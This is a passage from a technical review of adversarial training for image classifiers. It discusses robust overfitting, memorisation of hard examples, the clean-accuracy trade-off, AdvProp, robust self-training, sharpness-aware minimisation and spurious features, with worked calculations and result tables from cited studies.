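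They also gave the unlearnable images random labels. PGD training still fitted nearly all of them under attack, and robust test accuracy was almost the same throughout training as with the correct labels. Randomising the labels of the same number of learnable images seriously reduced robust test accuracy. This is good evidence that the correct labels of unlearnable images do little to make a ResNet-18 more robust.

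The evidence that uncertainty on these particular images makes a teacher good is less direct. A teacher with high entropy on unlearnable images may give softer labels for every image, and the four teachers also differ in size and training. They trained on CIFAR-10 themselves, so they may be confident about some hard images because they memorised them, whereas the theorem assumes that neither of its two teachers relies on noise. It would be more convincing to take one confident teacher and soften only its predictions for the unlearnable images.

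### Hard examples and memorisation

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with ordinary labels. They ranked CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. Slightly softening the labels of the hardest images raised robust accuracy, while softening those of the easiest images lowered it. Because no teacher was involved, this supports the idea that it matters which images have soft labels. Their proposed training method smooths each label in proportion to the image's difficulty.

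Their explanation starts with the effect of an attack on the gradient. Take a logistic classifier and two correctly classified examples, a hard one with a margin of 1 and an easy one with a margin of 5. An attack that lowers both margins by 1 raises the probability of error from 27% to 50% for the hard example, but only from 0.7% to 1.8% for the easy one. Adversarial training therefore increases the influence on the weights much more for hard examples than for easy ones. Lee and colleagues prove a version of this and confirm it with measurements on CIFAR-10.

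They then removed the 10,000 hardest or easiest images from the training set.

| Training images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

The gain of about 1.6 points is modest but meaningful, because removing the same number of easy images as a control had the opposite effect. This experiment comes close to distinguishing memorisation from Xu and Zhang's optimiser-based explanation, but Lee and colleagues don't report whether the curvature of the loss also changed.

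One test for memorisation compared networks trained with and without the 5,000 hardest images. Networks trained on these images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, while networks trained without them scored close to 0%. Networks classified many easy images correctly under attack even without training on them. The low score on unseen hard images is partly due to the ranking, which selects images that networks keep getting wrong. But together with the near-perfect score after training, it shows that networks fit these images without learning how to classify others like them.

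The hard images are not pure noise, though. Training on just 10,000 images gave the following test accuracies.

| Training images | Standard training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

A standard network learned almost as much from the hard images as from the easy ones, but adversarial training on the hard images gave a robust accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. The hard images seem to contain plenty of useful features that an attacker can erase. This would explain why more images become unlearnable as the attack radius grows. The explanation differs from Lee and Chung's model, in which an unlearnable example has a strong, robust feature that the network can't represent.

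Lee and colleagues' data model includes examples that a network cannot learn robustly. A normal example has one strong coordinate with mean αy and many weak ones with mean βy, where β < ε < α. A hard example has the weak coordinates but, instead of the strong one, a "memorisation" coordinate whose mean is αy in training and only βy on new data. Adversarial training ignores the weak coordinates and puts weight on the strong and memorisation coordinates in proportion to the numbers of normal and hard examples.

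From this they derive that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy on both normal and hard test examples, lowers clean accuracy on normal ones and raises it on hard ones. A weakness of the derivation is that, in their formulas, the number of hard examples affects the accuracies only through the classifier's constant offset. With two balanced, symmetric classes, this offset should be zero, and adding hard examples would then not change the accuracies.

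The formula for normal examples also leaves out the attacker's ability to change the memorisation coordinate, and including it repairs the argument for robust accuracy. If r is the number of hard examples per normal one, the offset is zero and the noise has standard deviation 1, then

robust accuracy on normal examples = Φ(α − ε − εr)

At α = 2 and ε = 0.5, robust accuracy on normal examples is 93.3% without hard examples, 91.5% with one hard example for every four normal ones, and 84.1% with equal numbers of each. Clean accuracy on normal examples stays at 97.7%. As in Lee and Chung's proof, robust accuracy falls because memorisation gives the attacker a new direction to exploit. But Lee and Chung prove that gradient descent leads to memorisation, whereas Lee and colleagues assume a coordinate that is reliable in training and unreliable afterwards.

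### Features shared between classes

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) proposes that robust overfitting also involves losing features that the network had already learned. For example, cars and trucks both have wheels, so a network can't use wheels to distinguish them, but it can use wheels to help rule out the other eight classes in CIFAR-10. According to the paper, networks use such shared features early in adversarial training and rely on them less as they overfit.

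A one-hot label limits how much a shared feature can reduce the loss. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30 on a picture of a car. If it relies only on wheels, it can at best split the probability evenly between car and truck, which leaves a loss of 0.69. To reduce the loss further, it needs features specific to cars. Wei and colleagues argue that at this stage the network stops using the shared features, because they raise the scores of wrong classes.

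The loss doesn't quite explain why training drops shared features. If car-specific features add 2 to the car score and wheels add 3 to both the car and truck scores, dropping the wheels raises the loss from about 0.17 to 0.80, so something else must favour dropping them. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, could do so once the car-specific features are strong enough that the wheels hardly affect the training loss. The attack could also be responsible, since Wei and colleagues prove for an artificial data model that a larger attack radius makes training more likely to eliminate shared features.

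One measure of feature sharing between classes multiplies each activation in the last hidden layer by its weight in the score for the image's true class, which shows how much each hidden feature contributes to that score. It averages these contributions over perturbed test images of each class, computes the cosine similarity between the averages for each pair of classes, and adds up the positive similarities. A high total means that the network uses many of the same features for different classes.

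In a 200-epoch run of PGD training on CIFAR-10, the total rose between epoch 70 and epoch 108, when robust test accuracy peaked, and was much lower at the end. Wei and colleagues report that the best network used more shared features than the overfitted one across several datasets, architectures and attack norms. With distillation, which reduced overfitting, the total barely changed between the best and last epochs. Heat maps of individual images showed a similar pattern. For one car, the best network used the whole vehicle, including the wheels, while the last network used only the roof. But Wei and colleagues chose images that the last network got wrong, so these maps illustrate the hypothesis rather than test it.

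All of this evidence is correlational. A network that memorises its training images becomes more confident in single classes, which could lower the similarity between classes as a side effect. Wei and colleagues expect memorisation to happen at the same time.

### Telling the explanations apart

The accounts differ on which images need soft labels. If memorising hard images causes the decline, softening the labels of those images should be enough. If losing shared features causes it, easy images should benefit too, because a one-hot label on a typical car also discourages the network from using wheels, which trucks also have. Lee and colleagues found that softening easy labels reduced robustness, which supports the memorisation account. However, they spread the probability evenly over all classes, so a car's label gave trucks no more probability than frogs. A fairer test of the shared-feature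 account would give easy images a teacher's probabilities and keep one-hot labels for the hard ones.

Training on only two classes would distinguish the explanations more clearly. A feature shared by both classes can't help tell them apart, so losing it can't reduce robustness. Lee and Chung's theorem concerns two classes and predicts overfitting whenever a few examples are unlearnable. If networks trained only on cats and dogs, for example, showed the usual decline in robustness late in training, something other than the loss of shared features would have to be causing it.

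## When adversarial training raises or lowers clean accuracy

The robustness theorems mostly don't show whether adversarial training raises or lowers clean accuracy. In Li and Li's 2024 model, for example, standard training already has almost no clean test error, so adversarial training can barely improve clean accuracy. On photographs, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but in a few experiments, training with adversarial examples raised it.

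### What robustness costs on images

In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) compared standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Clean test accuracy was 95.2% after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training with PGD. Both networks classified every clean training image correctly, and the adversarially trained one also classified every perturbed training image correctly. The network was therefore large enough to fit both the clean and the perturbed training images, and the 7.9-point drop in clean accuracy appeared only on new images.

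The cost depends on the dataset. In Li and Li's 2024 experiments, it ranged from 0.15 points on MNIST to 9.5 on CIFAR-10.

Newer methods have reduced the loss of clean accuracy less than one might expect. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report 87.49% clean accuracy for PGD training of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, and 87.54% for a method they designed to reduce this loss. They also compared twelve methods on a smaller network. The method with the highest clean accuracy, 85.5%, had the lowest robust accuracy, 37.2%.

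One of their experiments suggests that part of the loss in clean accuracy is unnecessary for robustness. They selected training images that a network classified correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify, and weakened the training perturbations for those images alone. Robust accuracy hardly changed, while clean accuracy improved at suitable settings. Weakening the perturbations for the other images seriously reduced robustness. The full method raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy only slightly, from 82.92% to 83.69% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.56% to 58.53% on CIFAR-100.

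### How correct information can raise clean error

The trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues described requires classes that overlap under attack, and Yang and colleagues found no such overlap in standard image datasets. Before that, in 2019, Raghunathan and colleagues built a regression problem in which adversarial training raises clean error even though the best predictor is also robust and no perturbation changes the right answer. The training objective is convex, so bad local minima can't be the cause.

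Most inputs in this problem are whole numbers, and a few lie a distance ε to either side of one. The correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, so the true function is a staircase. Training labels contain random noise. The attacker can move an input by ε within its step, which never changes the correct output. The learner fits a smooth curve, with a penalty for bending.

When the target function is a staircase and there are 40 training examples, standard training finds a nearly straight line, which is correct at the whole numbers and slightly wrong beside them. Adversarial training has to make the curve flat around each training input, so the curve bends sharply between steps. Most training inputs fall on the first five steps. Beyond those, the straight line keeps rising as it should, while the adversarially trained curve extrapolates badly and has the higher clean error.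 With 25,000 examples, the training set covers every step, and adversarial training has the lower clean error because it also gets the rare inputs beside the whole numbers right.

Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar loss of clean accuracy in small samples when they added randomly chosen perturbations to the training set, so the loss doesn't require an attacker to choose the worst perturbation.

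The result reverses when the true function is flat. A robust predictor is then also a simple one, and adversarial training has the lower clean error at every sample size tested. Adversarial training forces the curve to be level around each input, which makes it less sensitive to errors in individual labels. This benefit depends on label noise, because without noise both methods learn the flat line from a single example.

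To see which case real images resemble, Raghunathan and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1,250 images up to the full 50,000, at radii of 1/255 to 4/255. Adversarial training gave higher clean error than standard training, and the gap shrank as the training set grew, as in the staircase example. With only about 100 images, adversarial training was sometimes slightly more accurate, which the staircase example doesn't explain. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, adversarial training gave lower clean error, especially with few images, as in the flat-function example. Tsipras and colleagues had reported that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on MNIST, which Raghunathan and colleagues attribute to an initialisation that kept adversarial training from converging.

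These comparisons make a shortage of data a plausible cause of the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They don't establish that more data would close the gap, since that requires extrapolating beyond the 50,000 images available.

### A three-weight example

In a follow-up paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) worked out exactly when such perturbations raise clean error in linear regression without label noise. The learner chooses the shortest weight vector that fits its data. A version of their smallest example has only three weights.

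Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 10) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with the label 10. Standard training finds (0, 0, 10). We then add the perturbed input (0.1, 0.1, 0.99), whose correct output is also 10. The standard weights predict 9.9 for this input, so they aren't robust. To fit both inputs, the first two weights must add up to 1, and the solution with the smallest norm is (0.5, 0.5, 10).

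The first weight has moved towards its true value of 1, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0. Whether clean error rises depends on how much each coordinate varies among new inputs. If the mean squares of the first two coordinates are 1 and 10, then

standard training: 1 × 1² + 10 × 0² = 1

with the perturbed input: 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75

Fitting one more correctly labelled point has nearly tripled the clean error. If both coordinates had a mean square of 1, the error would have fallen from 1 to 0.5. In this example, the perturbed input raises the clean error when the second coordinate's mean square is more than three times the first's.

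The extra data can raise clean error because the learner is biased towards short weight vectors and treats all directions alike, while test error counts mistakes more heavily in directions where inputs vary more. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the extra data can't raise clean error if inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the training inputs and perturbations together determine every weight. They also prove that a large increase in clean error requires the true weight vector to be substantially longer than the one standard training finds. This condition is the linear counterpart of the staircase, where the true function is more complex than the line that nearly fits it.

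### How far unlabelled data closes the gap

The same analysis suggests a remedy called robust self-training. A standard network labels a large set of unlabelled inputs, and a second network then trains adversarially on these inputs together with the original data. The labels keep the second network's predictions close to the first's on typical inputs, where mistakes add most to clean error.

In the three-weight example, this means choosing, among all weights that fit both inputs, those whose predictions differ least from the standard predictor's on typical inputs. These weights are about (0.91, 0.09, 10) and give a clean error of 0.09. For linear regression with no label noise and unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training never has higher clean error than the standard predictor that supplied its labels, and that its robust error equals its clean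 error.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD training | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
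| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised the clean and robust accuracy of both adversarial methods. They also help standard training, so PGD training's clean accuracy of 91.8% should be compared with the 96.4% that standard training reaches with the same images. On that basis, the loss in clean accuracy from PGD training fell from 7.9 points to 4.6, which means that ten times as many images, with imperfect labels, removed less than half of the loss.

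Raghunathan and colleagues report that at smaller perturbation radii, robust self-training with PGD had lower clean error than standard training on the labelled images at every sample size. Robust self-training also uses unlabelled data, so we can't credit the gain to the perturbations alone.

Too little data may not fully explain the loss of clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues cite concurrent work by Min and colleagues, who found that a strong enough attacker causes this loss even with infinite data, because the perturbations change the right answer. With a weaker attacker, the loss first grows and then shrinks as the sample size increases.

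### Features that adversarial training never picks up

Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, argue that adversarial training can fail to learn some useful features. They start from Allen-Zhu and Li's idea that a class usually has several features, any one of which is enough to recognise it. In their example, each class has two features. Both appear in 60% of its images, only the first appears in 20%, and only the second appears in the other 20%.

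Suppose a network has learned the first feature. Under standard training, learning the second always reduces the error, because the network can then classify the remaining 20% of images. Under adversarial training, a newly learned feature also has a drawback, because the filters that detect it respond weakly to many other features, and an attacker can exploit all these weak responses together.

With Zhou and Pei's numbers, learning the second feature raises the probability of the right class under attack from 0% to about 20% on images that contain only that feature, but lowers it from about 52% to 21% on images that contain both. Images with both features are three times as common, so the average error under attack rises by about 15 points, and adversarial training does not immediately favour learning the second feature. Without it, the network has lower clean accuracy on images that contain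 only that feature.

This is an obstacle early in learning, not a permanent conflict. If the filters for the second feature became as clean as those for the first, learning it would reduce the error by about 12 points, by the same formula, but training would have to pass through a worse state first. Zhou and Pei compare errors before and after learning and don't prove that gradient descent gets stuck, so their argument is weaker than the theorems on patch models. Still, it suggests why guidance from a standard network, which has learned both features, might help.

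Adversarial training also leaves atypical training images unfitted, as Sanyal and colleagues found, which costs accuracy on similar test images.

### Adversarial examples as extra training data

The clearest reported gain on ordinary images comes from AdvProp, which Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. The method trains on clean images and adversarial copies together but keeps separate batch normalisation statistics for each.

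Batch normalisation rescales each hidden feature by subtracting its mean over the current batch and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a feature has mean 0 on clean images and mean 2 on adversarial ones, with standard deviation 1 in both cases. In an evenly mixed batch, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation about 1.41, so an average clean image gets a value of −0.71 instead of 0. AdvProp avoids this by sending adversarial images through an auxiliary set of normalisation layers, while clean and adversarial images share all the other weights. After training, the auxiliary layers are no longer needed, and the network classifies clean images using the clean statistics.

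On EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, Xie and colleagues report these gains over ordinary training:

| Test set | Contents | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary photographs | 0.7% |
| ImageNet-C | Photographs with noise, blur and other corruptions | 6.5% |
| ImageNet-A | Unmodified photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong | 7.0% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Photographs with their textures replaced | 4.8% |

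A larger network, EfficientNet-B8, reached 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet, then the best result without extra data. Larger networks gained more, which fits Xie and colleagues' view that the adversarial examples prevent overfitting. The gains on altered or unusual images were about seven to ten times the gain on ordinary ones, so adversarial training helped most when test images differed from the training set.

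*Fast AdvProp* (2022) treats AdvProp's accuracy gain as real and tries to keep it with less computation. It also tests the original method on a fixed compute budget, which allows 15 epochs with a five-step attack, and accuracy drops severely, to 66.8%. Each batch needs about five gradient computations for the attack and two for training, so the 15 epochs take about as much computation as 105 epochs of standard training. At that budget, the method makes too few passes over the data to learn well. Adversarial examples may therefore not be the best use of a fixed amount of computing power.

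The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) presents AdvProp as an exception to the usual loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. The exception depends on AdvProp's goal, which is to improve accuracy on clean images by using adversarial ones in training. Mądry and colleagues instead train only on perturbed images and aim for robustness.

Some attacks don't reduce clean accuracy even without separate statistics. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained on the worst of ten random shifts and rotations (up to 30 degrees) of each CIFAR-10 image. Clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy under the worst rotation or shift rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. But training on a single random rotation and shift per image gave just as good clean accuracy, at 95.1%. The clean gain therefore came from training on varied images, and choosing the worst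 ones improved only robustness. Claims about max-norm attacks need the same control, with random perturbations of equal size and an equal amount of computation.

### Robust networks as a starting point for other tasks

Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on the task it was used on but raise it on a later one. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, a 2020 study, used networks trained on ImageNet, with and without adversarial training, as the starting point for 12 other classification tasks, object detection and instance segmentation (outlining each object in an image). The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet, but they consistently matched or beat the standard ones on the new tasks.

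A possible reason is that many fragile patterns are specific to the original dataset. A network that relies on them scores well on ImageNet test images, which contain the same patterns, but benefits less from them on other datasets. Ilyas and colleagues showed that fragile patterns predict the label on test images from the same dataset, which makes this explanation plausible. The transfer results alone don't confirm it, because adversarial training changes many properties of a network at once.

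The result is consistent with the losses on CIFAR-10. In those experiments, the training and test images came from the same collection, whereas in transfer the relevant clean accuracy is on a different task, after further training on that task.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

An attacker can't make arbitrarily small changes to a sentence, as they can to a pixel, because words are discrete. Language models convert each word or word fragment into a vector, called an embedding, and adversarial training can perturb that vector instead. The perturbed vector usually doesn't match any actual word, so this training protects against an attack that nobody could carry out by typing. Its main potential benefit is better accuracy on ordinary text.

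The evidence here is thinner than for images. The 2021 survey describes using adversarial examples to learn embeddings, with claimed state-of-the-art results on visual question answering, visual commonsense reasoning and matching images to text. These tasks combine images with language, so we can't infer from them whether a model that reads only text would benefit. The top scores could also be due to the model or its training data rather than the perturbations. I would treat a gain in clean accuracy from perturbed embeddings as a reasonable hypothesis, with much less evidence than there is for AdvProp.

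### Perturbing the weights

The theorem on structured data that comes closest to a clean gain concerns a different kind of perturbation. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) perturbs the network's weights and leaves the inputs alone. At each step it moves the weights a distance τ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

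w̃ = w + τ · ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖

w ← w − η · ∇L(w̃)

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, prove that SAM generalises better than stochastic gradient descent for a particular data model and two-layer convolutional ReLU networks. They attribute this to SAM preventing the network from learning noise early in training, so it can learn the features. They consider the usual explanation of SAM, which relies on the curvature of the loss surface, insufficient here because ReLU makes the surface nonsmooth.

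A calculation in the two-patch model of Cao and colleagues, with ReLU activation, shows how weight perturbations could have this effect. Suppose each noise patch has length 10, and a filter whose response counts in favour of the positive class starts with length 1 and a response of 0.1 to the noise patch of one positive example. Ordinary gradient descent adds a multiple of this noise patch to the filter, so the response grows and the network begins to memorise the example.

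SAM first moves the filter against the noise patch. A shift of 0.02 in that direction lowers the response by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, from 0.1 to −0.1. ReLU is flat below zero, so the gradient from this patch is zero and the filter doesn't learn the noise.

The weight perturbation can't switch off the signal in this way. Positive examples contain αu and negative ones −αu, so the filter always responds to the signal patch of one class or the other. Gradient descent strengthens a response to αu and weakens a response to −αu, in both cases by adding a multiple of u to the filter. The perturbation may change which class the filter responds to, but the update still moves the filter towards the signal.

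This requires τ to be large enough to push the noise responses below zero while they are still small, which fits the emphasis on early training. The calculation is for one filter and one noise patch. With many examples in a batch, SAM divides its shift among many noise patches, so τ must be larger.

The argument doesn't carry over directly to adversarial training, partly because SAM shifts each filter separately, whereas an attacker makes one change to a patch and every filter responds to it. In the example, an input perturbation of length 0.1 could cancel the response of one filter. The attacker would need a perturbation of length about 1 to cancel the responses of 100 filters pointing in nearly orthogonal directions. If α is also 1, an attack of that size could erase the signal.

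SAM also leaves the data unchanged, so each update adds the signal at full strength, whereas an input attack shrinks the signal to α − ε and slows the learning of it. In the models of Li and Li (2025) and of Lee and Chung, the training attack weakens the signal but leaves the noise patches alone, and the network memorises. Input perturbations can therefore encourage the memorisation that SAM prevents. To prove that adversarial training raises clean accuracy, one would need a model in which the attack disrupts the learning of noise more than it slows the learning of the signal.

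### When the test distribution changes

AdvProp's largest gains were on images unlike the training set. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses a simple case of such a difference, in which a misleading feature predicts the label during training but not afterwards. In a standard example, most water birds in the training photographs appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A classifier may learn to rely on the background and then fail on a water bird photographed on land.

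In their model, a core feature always agrees with the label, and a spurious feature agrees with it with probability ζ during training, both with Gaussian noise. At test time the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time, so it doesn't help predict the label. A feature's separability measures how far apart its two possible means are relative to the noise. In one dimension with noise of standard deviation 1, core and spurious features with means ±α and ±s have separability α² and s², respectively.

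Analysing every step of adversarial training would be difficult, so Wang, Pan and Wang analyse a two-stage version. They fit a linear classifier to clean data, perturb the training data against it once, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. Then they compare the two classifiers on unperturbed, balanced test data.

They find that ℓ₂ perturbations generally reduce accuracy on the balanced test data or fail to improve it reliably. A small max-norm perturbation improves accuracy across a wide range of separabilities when the spurious correlation is moderate. When the correlation is strong, the perturbation helps only if the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one.

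A simpler classifier explains this pattern. Linear discriminant analysis gives each independent feature a weight equal to its average for the positive class divided by its variance within the class. The core feature has average α. The spurious one has average (2ζ − 1)s, because it sometimes points the wrong way. A max-norm attack subtracts ε from both averages, which removes a larger share of the smaller one. Reliance on the spurious feature therefore falls when

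(2ζ − 1) · s < α

and rises when the inequality is reversed. The table shows how strong the spurious feature can be before a small max-norm perturbation starts to do harm.

| Agreement with the label in training, ζ | Largest s/α at which the perturbation helps |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5 |
| 75% | 2 |
| 90% | 1.25 |
| 95% | 1.11 |
| 99% | 1.02 |

An ℓ₂ attack instead shifts each feature's average in proportion to the feature's weight. The spurious feature varies in sign within each class, so it has a larger variance than the core feature and a smaller weight relative to its average. The attack therefore reduces the spurious average by a smaller fraction than the core average, and the model relies more on the spurious feature.

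The effects are modest at small radii. With α = s = 1, ζ = 70% and ε = 0.1, the max-norm perturbation raises balanced test accuracy from 83.0% to 83.4% for this simpler classifier. With s = 2 and ζ = 95%, it lowers accuracy from 60.8% to 60.1%.

These gains exist only because the test distribution changed. The first classifier in the two-stage analysis is by definition the most accurate linear classifier on the clean training distribution, so the second can't be more accurate on that distribution. A classifier that relies less on the background loses accuracy on photographs where the background is informative and gains accuracy where the background is misleading.

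Wang, Pan and Wang confirmed the pattern with artificial two-dimensional data, in the two-stage version and with perturbations recomputed at every training step. They didn't test it on photographs, where separability is hard to measure. The main text's accuracy formula for perturbed data mistakenly omits a factor of one half that appears in the appendix's derivation, and the equation for the second classifier mistakenly uses the first classifier's weight instead of the new weight given by the derivation. The training experiments don't depend on these formulas, and the simpler calculation above agrees with the experiments about when adversarial training helps.

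### When to expect a clean gain

Adversarial training can raise clean accuracy if standard training relies on details that won't help on the test inputs, and if the attack weakens those details more than it weakens the real features. Such details include errors in individual labels, as with the flat function, and a moderately reliable background. A gain is more likely when the target is simple, because the network can then become robust without learning a more complicated function from too few examples.

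Adversarial training is more likely to improve accuracy when the perturbation radius is small compared with the features the network needs. It also helps to keep clean images in training with their own normalisation statistics, as AdvProp does, and to have a large network and enough computing power for many passes over the data. Any gain is likely to be larger on corrupted images or a new task than on test images from the original dataset.

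Ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 meets few of these conditions. The fragile features that the attack removes predict the test labels, every training image is perturbed, and the labelled set seems too small for the task. It is reasonable to expect clean accuracy to fall by roughly 8 to 10 points.
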